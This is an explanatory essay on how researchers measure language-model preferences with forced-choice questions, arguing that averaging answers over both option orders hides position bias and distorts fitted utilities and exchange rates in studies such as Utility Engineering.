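# Averaging over both option orders when measuring the preferences of language models, and what it hides

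## How model preferences are measured, and why both orders are asked

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude will say which of two things they prefer if a user asks. Researchers collect many such answers to work out what the models favour, a practice known as preference elicitation. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from a capable system depends on its goals and values as well as its abilities. Several later groups have copied the study's method.

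Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced-choice questions, which make the model pick one of two options and don't allow it to answer "neither" or "equal". The answer can depend on how the options are listed, because many models tend to pick the option in a particular position or with a particular letter. Researchers therefore ask each question twice, the second time with the options swapped, and average the results. Published claims that models have coherent values are based on these averages.

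### One question in two orders

A forced-choice prompt looks like this:

> Which of these two events would you rather see happen?
>
> Option A: You receive a kayak.
>
> Option B: You receive a horse.
>
> Answer with one letter, A or B, and nothing else.

The same prompt with its options swapped:

> Which of these two events would you rather see happen?
>
> Option A: You receive a horse.
>
> Option B: You receive a kayak.
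>
> Answer with one letter, A or B, and nothing else.

Here x is the kayak and y is the horse. The first-order probability, p1, is the probability that the model picks x when x comes first. The second-order probability, p2, is the probability that it picks x when x comes second. The model picks x by answering "A" in the first prompt and "B" in the second.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model answers "A" nine times out of ten to the first prompt and seven times out of ten to the second. Then p1 is 0.9, and p2 is 0.3 because "A" stands for the horse in the second prompt. The order-averaged probability, (p1 + p2)/2, is 0.6, and the position effect, (p1 - p2)/2, is 0.3. Most studies keep only the average, which would show a mild preference for the kayak. But the model usually chose the kayak in one order and the horse in the other, which makes this an order-dependent pair.

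An experimenter can obtain p1 and p2 by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to "A" and to "B" as its next piece of text. The second method takes fewer queries but is often unavailable. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, note that Anthropic does not report these probabilities and that OpenAI withholds them when its GPT-6 Luna model reasons before answering.

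Swapping the options does not show whether a model favours a letter or a position. In the usual template, "A" always labels the top option, so a model that favours the letter "A" gives the same answers as a model that favours the first option, whichever order is used. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering over scientific literature, had the same problem with four options. Its system chose D on 22 of 50 questions, but D was also the last option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and still could not separate the two causes, because each position kept its letter.

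Separating a model's bias towards a letter from its bias towards a place takes an experiment that assigns letters and places independently. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) did this with survey questions and found both biases, though the one towards "A" tended to be stronger, particularly in smaller models. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) replaced the letters with rare symbols and shuffled them, and the bias changed unpredictably. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that place mattered more than letter on legal multiple-choice questions. Which bias is stronger seems to vary with the model and the material. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as unsettled. The distinction makes no difference to the average, because either bias helps x in one order and hurts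 it in the other, so "position effect" here covers both.

### Preference, indifference and utility

Mazeika and colleagues call an agent's preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, two conditions from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. Preferences over a set of outcomes are complete if, for every pair, the agent either prefers one outcome or is indifferent between the two. They are transitive if an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Someone who prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak violates transitivity.

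Indifference has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. An indifferent agent values two options equally, so any small improvement to one settles the choice. If a kayak is one of the options, for example, adding a free paddle makes the agent choose it. An agent with a preferential gap also has no preference, but a small improvement may not create one. A person torn between two careers may still have no preference after one employer adds a hundred dollars to the salary. Completeness allows indifference but not preferential gaps. In a forced choice, the model picks a letter whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

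If an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. The function gives each outcome a number, and x gets a higher number than y exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling or cubing all of them would represent the same preferences. Saying that a model has a utility function in this sense means only that its choices fit a single ranking, possibly with ties, though a model's choices could easily fail to do so.

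### The procedure in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika, Yin and their co-authors, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes to test this. Some outcomes concern the model ("You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), and others concern the world (an asteroid strike, a fall in global poverty). They showed pairs of outcomes to 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. An appendix lists 28 open models for most of the experiments, so the main result presumably uses a subset. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

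Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and the procedure queries 8,965 of them, about 7 percent. It starts with a random batch and fits utilities to the answers. It then selects more pairs of outcomes that have similar utilities and have appeared in few comparisons, queries those pairs and fits the utilities again. The data therefore over-represent close calls, where a bias towards one position is most likely to decide the answer.

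The researchers ask the model about each pair ten times in each order, at the default level of randomness, and pool the counts. If the model picks the kayak nine times out of ten in one order and three times out of ten in the other, the pooled result is 12 out of 20, or 0.6. Because each order has the same number of answers, the pooled share equals the order-averaged probability. The rest of the analysis uses only this share, not p1 and p2 separately.

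Real answers fluctuate, and no fixed ranking predicts a share of 0.6. The study therefore fits a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The model predicts that x beats y whenever the draw for x comes out higher:

$$\Pr(x \text{ beats } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

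Here d is the difference between the two means, s is the combined spread of the two draws, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives a probability of 0.5 when d is zero and close to 1 when d is large and positive. Fitting means adjusting the 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The formula has no term for position. As a check, the researchers compare the fitted utilities with the model's choices on random pairs they left out of the fitting.

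The paper's main claim is that the preferences of current models "exhibit high degrees of structural coherence", and that this coherence emerges with scale. By its measures, larger models answer more decisively, have fewer cycles in their preferences and follow the fitted utilities more closely. The paper concludes that value systems have already emerged in AI systems "in a meaningful sense".

The later version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference keeps the headline claim and strengthens it in one place, saying that the work "establishes for the first time" that language models have meaningful values in the decision-theoretic sense. It also gives details that the February 2025 version left vague, including the number of pairs and the ten answers per order. A new comparison shows that a utility function fits a simulated model that answers at random very badly.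 This rules out pure noise as an explanation of the main result, but not a model that answers by content on easy pairs and by position on hard ones. A new appendix on limitations discusses the unstated baseline against which a model judges an outcome, the use of models as stand-ins for people, and moral rules that utilities express poorly, but not option order. Mazeika and colleagues defend their averaging in a separate appendix, as a way of capturing indifference.

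Other groups have used variations of the procedure. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to a model ten times each and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choice shares. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 such rankings, then tested whether promising a model an outcome it ranks highly improves its work. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) made 12,500 comparisons in random order. Randomising balances the two orders over the whole experiment, but a particular pair may appear in only one order, and the paper notes that its error intervals do not correct for order effects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) handles order more carefully. It shows both orders equally often and draws the label letters at random, which weakens the link between letter and position, but it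 also combines the answers into one table of preferences.

### Why experimenters swap the options

Asking in only one order is risky because position effects can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923, and in the median run, position rather than content decided 40 percent of the items. With only one order, a researcher could easily mistake a position effect for a preference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, averages over both orders for this reason.

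The remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position. Suppose the model would choose x with probability m based on content alone, and that being listed first adds b to an option's probability. Then the model chooses x with probability p1 = m + b when x is first and p2 = m - b when x is second. The average of p1 and p2 is m, so the experimenter does not need to know how large b is or which position it favours.

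This calculation assumes that position has an equal and opposite effect in the two orders. The average can be computed even when that assumption fails, and near the ends of the scale it cannot hold. If m is 0.95 and b is 0.2, p1 would have to be 1.15. A probability cannot exceed 1, so averaging 1 with the 0.75 from the other order gives 0.875 instead of 0.95. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* similarly describes the net effect of position in its data as compression towards 0.5. Counterbalancing removes the tilt towards one option but makes the preference look somewhat weaker.

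This trade-off is acceptable for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know which of two texts a judge picks more often overall, or how two groups differ on average, needs an estimate free of tilt and can accept some compression. The average is less suited to determining whether a particular respondent has any preference about a particular pair. Psychologists make a similar distinction when they use the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort items into categories. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) recommends counterbalancing the order of the test's two main tasks. It also cautions that a single score is adequate for comparing group means but not reliable enough to diagnose one person's attitude.

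Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, use an exam to illustrate the danger of averaging over both option orders when testing language models. One student ignores the questions and ticks whichever answer is listed first. If half the papers list the two answers in reverse, this student chooses each answer exactly 50 percent of the time, and the examiner may mistake that for balanced judgement. The average correctly measures how often the student chose each answer, but not whether the student weighed them.

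Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical magnitudes, have argued for decades over pooling results from both orders. Their observers compare two lights or two sounds, in both orders, and say which is stronger. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, hold that pooling is justifiable only if performance does not depend on order, and they cite evidence from several senses that it does. In their model, an observer is undecided unless the perceived difference passes a threshold. They also object to forcing a choice, because this turns undecided cases into guesses, which are themselves biased towards "first" or "second". Gustav Fechner and most of the other early psychophysicists let observers answer "equal", but this custom lapsed when signal detection theory, an account of decisions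 under noise, came into use.

Some recent work with language models again allows a third answer. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a model that compares two solutions to a problem may reply that it has no preference. The method keeps a preference only if the model gives it in both orders, and picks a winner at random when its two answers disagree. This requires no more questions than averaging. Unlike a person who remembers the first question, a model can answer each order afresh, so an experimenter who asks both has p1 and p2 for every pair and can compare them before combining them.

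## What the average of two answers keeps and what it discards

Averaging turns two numbers into one, so models that behave very differently can end up with the same result. A model that always picks the first option has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. A model that always picks the second has p1 = 0 and p2 = 1, and a model that answers at random has 0.5 for both. Each of these models averages 0.5. The same thing happens away from the middle, as the two rows with an average of 0.75 show:

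| What the model does | p1 | p2 | Average | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the second option | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Picks x if x comes first, otherwise picks at random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Picks x three times out of four in either order | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

### What one user would see

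*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* points out that a user receives only one sampled response, so an aggregate can look stable while individual conversations differ. Suppose a user asks about the kayak and the horse, with the kayak first. The model that always picks the first option chooses the kayak, the model that always picks the second chooses the horse, and the random model could choose either. If the user repeats the question word for word, only the random model may change its answer.

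The two models that average 0.75 also differ. One always picks the kayak over the horse when the kayak is listed first, but only half the time when it is listed second. The other picks the kayak three quarters of the time in either order.

If many users ask and half of them list the kayak first, the average correctly gives the share who will hear "kayak". But real users may not divide evenly. A shopping assistant built on a fixed template might always list the sponsor's product first. If the underlying model always picks the first option, it will recommend the sponsor's product to every customer, even though its order-averaged probability of choosing that product is 0.5.

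Won and colleagues put a dilemma to several models 20 times in each order. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so averaging over the two orders gave each option a probability of 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and chose the same option with a probability of 0.93.

The raw counts easily distinguish Opus's behaviour from coin-flipping. A model that flipped a fair coin would answer "B" 40 times in a row about once in a trillion attempts. Even with the ten answers per order that Mazeika and colleagues collected, 20 identical letters would come up by chance only about once in half a million attempts. Pooling the two orders removes this distinction.

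Weaker position effects are harder to distinguish from chance. Won and colleagues calculate that, in their design, an indifferent model would favour the same letter in both orders on about 34 percent of dilemmas by luck alone.

### How much the average leaves open

If the average is near 0 or 1, the position effect must be small. For an average of m, the size of the effect cannot exceed the smaller of m and 1 - m. At an average of 0.95, it is at most 0.05. At 0.5, the effect can be anything from -0.5 to 0.5.

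An average above 0.75 means that the model favours x in both orders, because if p2 were 0.5 or less, p1 would have to be greater than 1. An average below 0.25 means that it favours y in both orders. A reader can't tell from an average between 0.25 and 0.75, inclusive, whether the model's choice depends on the order. With ten answers per order, 16 choices of x out of 20 must include at least six in each order, but 15 could be ten in one order and five in the other. The ambiguous averages are therefore those for close calls, which the sampling procedure in *Utility Engineering* is designed to find.

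A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so p1 and p2 must each be 0 or 1, and their average can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 0.5 then means that the answer changed with the order, not that the model answers at random, but it doesn't show whether the model favours the option listed first or the one listed second. A single pair also can't show a graded preference. A finer measure of strength, such as a fitted utility curve provides, has to come from comparisons with other options.

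*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks four models which of two attributes a future update should improve, and counts a pair as a tie if the two orders disagree. According to its appendix, this pulls the scores of position-sensitive models towards 50 percent and widens their error intervals. As an invented example, suppose honesty wins 90 percent of the comparisons in which both orders agree, but the orders disagree in 40 percent of all its comparisons. Honesty's score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

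The effect can be much larger in real data. In the runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examined, option position determined the answer for between 8 and 84 percent of the items, depending on the run. Leaving those items out changed the measured preference for model-written text by 0.145 on average, and by as much as 0.424.

### One life against thirty dollars

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist reran parts of *Utility Engineering* and reported an example from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One option saved a person, whom the prompt identified as Muslim, from a terminal illness, and the other gave "you" $30. The model chose the money with 68 percent probability when the saved life was listed first, but chose the life with 99.999 percent probability when the money was listed first.

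If x is the saved life, p1 is 0.32 and p2 is 0.99999, which gives an average of 0.66 and a position effect of -0.34. The model leaned towards the money in one order and was almost certain to choose the life in the other. The average looks like a mild preference for saving the life, which the model showed in neither order.

Nostalgebraist also asked the model to explain its choices, which were "B" in both orders. When B was the $30, the model defended it as a tangible benefit to itself, and when B was saving a life, it described the impact as immeasurable.

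*Utility Engineering*'s first author, Mantas Mazeika, replied that when he tried the prompt, the model chose the life with a probability above 95 percent. He added that nearly all the sums of money were at the bottom of the fitted ranking. Nostalgebraist, who had offered the example to open a wider argument about how models interpret these questions, had seen the same ranking and did not dispute it. The example therefore shows what an average can conceal about one pair of options, not that the study ranked $30 above a life.

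Nostalgebraist then ran the prompt again and found that the probabilities varied between identical calls. Sometimes they favoured the money by about 60 to 40, and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. The model would also get "stuck" near one of these splits for several calls in a row. Mazeika had not noticed this, but he was sampling one answer at a time, which shows the chosen letter but not its probability.

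If the model always chose the life in the reversed order, the average for the life could be 0.66, 0.70, 0.95 or higher, depending on the call.

Some of this kind of variation is normal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated. They attribute this mainly to providers processing requests in batches, which affects the results, and to successive requests that may go to different hardware. But their probabilities moved around a steady average, and nostalgebraist saw jumps between two levels, so the cause may not be the same.

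Position effects can also change from run to run. In one comparison in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another on the same day. An experimenter who asks all the questions with the options in one order, and then all of them with the options reversed, risks averaging answers from two different states of the service. Alternating the orders would reduce that risk.

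Nostalgebraist also reworded the question to make clear that taking the $30 meant the person would die. A model reading the original might have thought it was only choosing which piece of news to hear. With the new wording, GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person more than 99.9 percent of the time in both orders. Mazeika fairly objected that making the options mutually exclusive changes the situations being compared. Still, an average of 0.66 would have been a poor guide to how the model answers when the trade-off is explicit.

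### How averaging shrinks a preference

Averaging can also weaken a real preference. This is easier to see with log-odds than with probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p). They are 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit. A language model computes its answers on a similar scale before converting them to probabilities.

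Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that act as judges, assume that position adds a constant amount on this scale:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = g + b, \qquad \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = g - b$$

Here g is the gap in value between x and y, and b is the position bonus, the advantage an option gets from coming first. The bonus is negative if the model favours whichever option comes second.

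A gap of 1 would give x a probability of 0.731 if position had no effect. With a position bonus of 3, the log-odds are 4 when x comes first and -2 when it comes second, so p1 is 0.982 and p2 is 0.119. Their average is 0.551, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.20. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (4 - 2)/2 = 1, the correct gap.

The probabilities give the wrong gap because of the ceiling at 1. Coming first adds only 0.251 to the 0.731 that x would have without a position effect, while coming second takes away 0.612. The larger the position bonus, the more the preference shrinks:

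| Position bonus | p1 | p2 | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.551 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 0.508 | 0.03 |

Cai and colleagues prove that this shrinkage occurs whenever g and b are both nonzero, but that the average always stays on the correct side of 0.5. The shrinkage is also uneven. With a position bonus of 3, a gap of 1 shrinks by four-fifths, while a gap of 5 shrinks by less than half, to 2.76. This unevenness causes problems when fitting a single curve to many averaged pairs.

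Pooling the two orders distorts human data in a similar way. In García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model, a bias in how undecided observers respond shifts the response curves for the two orders in opposite directions. Averaging the curves produces a flatter one, which makes the observers look less sensitive than they are.

### Which average to use

Averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds always give the same winner between two options. With either method, x wins exactly when p1 + p2 is greater than 1. But the strength of preference they give can differ widely. In the $30 example, the log-odds for the life are -0.75 and 11.5. Their average is 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.995, compared with 0.66 from averaging the probabilities.

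But that 0.995 is sensitive to small changes in probabilities close to 1. If the model had chosen the life with a probability of 0.99 in the reversed order instead of 0.99999, the log-odds method would have given 0.87. An experimenter who samples ten answers would probably see the model choose the life all ten times in either case, and the log-odds of ten out of ten are infinite. The method therefore needs the model's own probabilities, or a statistical model with a position term that estimates the gap from many comparisons.

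Averaging also assumes that position adds a constant amount. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *AnyJev Technical Report*, using 20 options on tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions. They moved every option through every position and averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If the assumption held exactly, reversing the original list would no longer change any answers after this correction. Reversal changed about 33 percent of answers on each of two tasks before the correction, and still changed 14 percent on one and 18 percent on the other afterwards. One possible reason is that an option's neighbours in the list matter as well as its position.

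On a task with two options, the share fell from 18 percent to zero. This does not test the assumption, because two options have only two orders, and the correction uses both whichever comes first.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes an earlier use of this technique, a 2023 method called PriDe. For a sample of questions, PriDe averages log-probabilities over rearranged options to estimate how strongly a model favours each letter. It then removes this estimated bias from the model's answers to the remaining questions, each of which is asked only once.

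Which average to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. The ordinary average correctly predicts how often users who list the options in random order will get x, even if the model has a strong position bias. The log-odds average estimates how the model would choose if position had no effect. This is closer to what people usually mean by a preference, but researchers can't observe it directly with a prompt that lists two options.

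### An early warning from survey research

Researchers had seen the effects of averaging before they began fitting utilities to models. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. It recorded the probability of each answer and measured how evenly the probability was spread, from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (every answer equally likely).

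When the models saw the answers in the survey's own order, how evenly they spread their probability across the answers depended mostly on model size. Small models put most of their probability on one answer, often "A", and larger models spread it more evenly. The question made little difference. Americans divide almost equally when asked their sex, and most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given model spread its probability about as evenly on both questions.

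The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample of them when there were too many. The base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, now scored close to 1 on every question, whatever their size. A small model that nearly always answered "A" was now almost indistinguishable from a larger one that spread its answers evenly.

The study takes this as evidence that the differences between base models came mainly from their biases rather than the content of the questions. That is probably right for the larger models, whose answers were more even to begin with. For the small models, shrinkage is another possible explanation, because the study averaged probabilities and a strong pull towards "A" could have flattened a modest response to the content.

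Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question after the adjustment, but they were still generally closer to uniform than to the US population's answers. Even for GPT-4, the closest match, answers were closer to the population's than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This undercut earlier claims about whose opinions language models represent. Previous research had found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics, but those were the groups whose answers to the surveys were closest to uniform.

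## How a fitted utility turns position bias into apparent strength of preference

Besides using fitted utilities to rank outcomes, researchers read the distance between two utilities as the strength of a preference, and some use it to calculate how many of one thing a model would trade for another. But the utilities are fitted to order-averaged shares, which look the same for a weak preference and for a stronger one that position often overrides. In both cases, the fitted utilities are close together or noisy.

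### What the means and variances represent

The Thurstonian formula gives the probability that x beats y as Φ(d/s), where d is the difference between their mean utilities and s² is the sum of their variances. An outcome's mean utility is its typical value to the model, and its variance measures how much that value changes from one question to the next. "You receive a horse" might have a large variance if the model's answers sometimes reflect the appeal of riding and sometimes the cost of a stable.

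Only the ratio of d to s affects the prediction. A share of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 0.25, and a share of 0.9 to a ratio of 1.28. A single pair can't show whether a low ratio comes from a small gap or from a lot of noise. The fit separates the two by using comparisons of each outcome with many others. The unit of d and s is still arbitrary, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged.

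### Adding a position bonus

Suppose a model's real utility gap between x and y is D, its noise is s, and it adds a position bonus b to whichever option comes first. Then

$$p_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D+b}{s}\right), \qquad p_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D-b}{s}\right)$$

and the order-averaged probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D+b}{s}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D-b}{s}\right)$$

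If s is much smaller than b, the graph of this average against D is a staircase. When D is below -b, the model picks y in both orders and the average is close to 0. When D is between -b and b, the model picks whichever option comes first and the average stays near 0.5. When D is above b, the model picks x in both orders and the average is close to 1.

The same curve also describes the model's choices when a coin toss decides the order and nobody records it. The model then picks x whenever D plus a random disturbance is above zero. The disturbance is the sum of the ordinary noise, which has variance s², and the bonus, which is +b or -b with equal chance and so has variance b². These are independent, so their variances add up to s² + b². The averaged curve is exactly the distribution function of this combined disturbance, so averaging turns a fixed bias into extra noise.

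If s = 0.5, b = 1 and D = 0.5, the model would choose x with probability 0.84 without a position effect. With the effect, p1 is 0.999, p2 is 0.159 and their average is 0.58. The bias contributes 80 percent of the combined variance of 1.25. These figures are invented but not extreme. The bonus here is twice as large as the noise, while the two orders in the example of the saved life and the $30 imply a bonus about 2.4 times as large as the noise.

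A Thurstonian model assumes that the noise is normal, with a single hump. The combined disturbance here has two humps, at -1 and +1. A normal curve with the same variance gives 0.67 for this pair, so it misses the averaged answer as well as the unbiased one. The next table keeps s and b the same and varies the gap:

| Real gap D | Without position effect | Average of both orders | Normal curve with matched variance |
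|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.691 | 0.530 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.579 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.814 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| 2 | over 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.963 |

The smooth curve is too high for small gaps and too low for large ones. An actual fit would not match the variance exactly, because the fitted width depends on which pairs the data contain. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure favours close calls, where the averaged curve is nearly flat. At D = 0, its slope is less than a seventh of the slope without a position effect. Such data should make the fit estimate even more noise, or smaller gaps.

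### From single pairs to a ranking

Fitting many outcomes together can produce graded preferences that the model never showed. Consider a model with no noise that adds a bonus of 1 to the utility of whichever option comes first. Its utilities are 1.5 for a kayak, 0.75 for a horse and 0 for a parrot. It picks the first option when comparing the kayak with the horse or the horse with the parrot, because those gaps are smaller than the bonus. It picks the kayak over the parrot in both orders. Averaging over both orders gives 0.5 for each of the first two pairs and 1 for the kayak over the parrot.

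No Thurstonian model in which all outcomes have the same variance can match these averages. In such a model, if the kayak ties with the horse and the horse ties with the parrot, the kayak must also tie with the parrot. The maximum-likelihood fit gives the kayak a 68 percent chance against the horse, the horse 68 percent against the parrot, and the kayak 83 percent against the parrot. The language model has no such probabilities, because it always gives the same answer for a given pair in a given order.

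*Utility Engineering* lets each outcome have its own variance, which gives another way to fit these comparisons. If the horse gets a very large variance, its two comparisons come out near 0.5 and the kayak can still beat the parrot almost every time. The fit is then nearly perfect, but it describes the model as very uncertain about the horse, which the model values at exactly 0.75. This stops working with a fourth outcome one step below the parrot, because the horse and the parrot would each need a much larger variance than the other.

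The compromise puts the three outcomes in the right order, including the kayak above the horse, which neither close comparison shows alone. If the bonus is the same for every pair, averaging distorts mainly the distances between utilities, not their ranking. The results in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* are consistent with this. For outcomes such as saving some number of people from one country, the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number (the mean rank correlation was 0.9998), though a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances.

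A position bonus that varies between pairs can also make the ranking wrong. Suppose the kayak's real advantage over the parrot is 1 and the horse's is 0.8, with noise of 0.5. If position adds 1.5 when the kayak is compared with the parrot and nothing when the horse is, then averaged over both orders, the kayak beats the parrot in 58 percent of answers and the horse beats it in 95 percent. These results make the horse look clearly better than the kayak. Comparing the two directly would correct the mistake, but *Utility Engineering* samples pairs with similar fitted utilities more often, so it would be less likely to select this pair.

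The paper's robustness checks would not reveal a general compression either. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the questions in seven languages, with new wording, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of letters, and found that the mean utilities correlated strongly. They used Pearson's correlation, which does not change when every distance between utilities is halved.

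### Exchange rates

The most widely repeated results in *Utility Engineering* depend on distances. The paper reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. To get such figures, Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different quantities N of each good:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + c$$

They then find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((c₁ − c₂)/a). The rate therefore depends on the difference in utility between equal quantities of the two goods, relative to how much utility rises with quantity.

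If position bias shrinks both distances by the same factor, the factor cancels and the exchange rate is correct. If it shrinks them by different factors, the rate is wrong, and the exponential magnifies the error. In an invented example, multiplying the number of lives by ten adds one unit of utility, and a life in one country is worth one unit more than a life in another, so the exchange rate is 10. If bias halves the gap between the countries but not the effect of numbers, the rate falls to the square root of 10, about 3.2. If it halves only the effect of numbers, the rate rises to 100.

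Shrinkage can be uneven even if b is constant, because averaging shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones. Small differences between countries would then shrink more than the effect of large differences in number, so the published rates would be too close to one and would understate the model's inequality between nationalities. A model might also rely on position more when it compares lives in two countries, an uncomfortable question, than when it compares saving ten people with saving a thousand from the same country. The averages can't show whether it does. Mazeika and colleagues discard goods whose utilities deviate too far from the logarithmic curve, but this filter would not catch the problem, because a logarithmic curve that has been compressed evenly is still logarithmic.

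*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also relied on distances between fitted utilities. It promised models a high-utility or a low-utility outcome if their writing won a competition, then tested whether a larger utility gap between the two outcomes predicted a larger difference in writing quality. It found no significant trend. Each extra unit of utility gap multiplied the odds that the high-utility text won by 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Distances distorted by position bias would make such a trend harder to detect. The main result, however, was that promising outcomes from the top third of the ranking produced no better writing than promising outcomes from the bottom third. Distorted distances are a poor explanation for that result, because the comparison needs only a roughly correct ranking.

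### Is order just one more source of variance?

A defender of the fitted utilities can accept all the algebra and deny that it matters. They can argue that a Thurstonian variance has always covered whatever makes choices fluctuate, and that order is one such influence among many, with no reason to treat it differently from the rest.

Much of this is right. The averaged curve is the distribution function of noise with variance s² + b², and if users list their options in random order, it predicts how often they will get each answer. If the total variance s² + b² is small compared with the gaps between outcomes, the bias b must be small too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more decisive averaged preferences than smaller ones, which is good evidence that position affects larger models less, relative to how far apart they place the outcomes.

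Noise is the variation that remains unpredictable after everything known has been taken into account. The fit treats the effect of option order as noise, even though the experimenter chose and recorded the order. In the worked example with s = 0.5, b = 1 and D = 0.5, someone who knows only the average and always bets on x is right 58 percent of the time. Someone who also knows the order, and bets on x when it comes first and on y when it comes second, is right 92 percent of the time. Knowing the order therefore removes most of the apparent randomness.

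The answers would also vary less than the fitted model implies. With ten answers in each order, x should win between 11 and 12 times out of 20 on average. If these were 20 independent draws with a probability of 0.58, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of 2.2 across repetitions of the experiment. The actual standard deviation would be 1.2, because the ten answers in the first order would hardly vary.

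Thurstone's model also attributes the variance to the outcomes themselves. Each outcome has its own fluctuating value, drawn independently of the others, whereas a bonus for the first position comes from the questionnaire. The bonus favors the first option in every question where it operates, so asking the same question in the same order a thousand times will not average it away.

The experimenter also knows the wording and language of each question, so the defence can fairly reply that these deserve separate treatment if order does. They should therefore also be kept out of the noise term when a study varies them. Order is the easiest to take out because there are only two orders and the study already uses both.

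### The same problem in psychophysics

Psychophysicists have a well-developed version of this argument. In a typical experiment, an observer hears a fixed standard, such as a one-second tone, and a test tone of varying length, in random order, and says which is longer. The experimenter plots how often the observer chooses the test tone at each length, and measures the steepness of the curve by the difference limen, which is how far the test tone's length must be from the point of equality before the observer chooses it 75 percent of the time.

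Ulrich and Vorberg (2013) summarise their 2009 result in *Estimation of discrimination performance in 2AFC tasks*. The usual curve averages two curves, one for each order. Biases can shift these in opposite directions, so a difference limen read from the pooled curve may be distorted by the bias. In the worked example above, the curve for each order has a limen of 0.34, but the pooled curve doesn't reach 75 percent until the gap is 1.0, so an experimenter using the pooled curve would conclude that the observer is only a third as sensitive as it really is.

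Pooling also hides the bias that causes the problem. When the standard and the test are identical, the observer's probabilities of choosing the test in the two orders must add up to 1, so the pooled curve passes through 0.5 however strongly the observer favours one position. Ulrich and Vorberg therefore fit a separate curve to each order and constrain the two curves to add up to 1 at that point.

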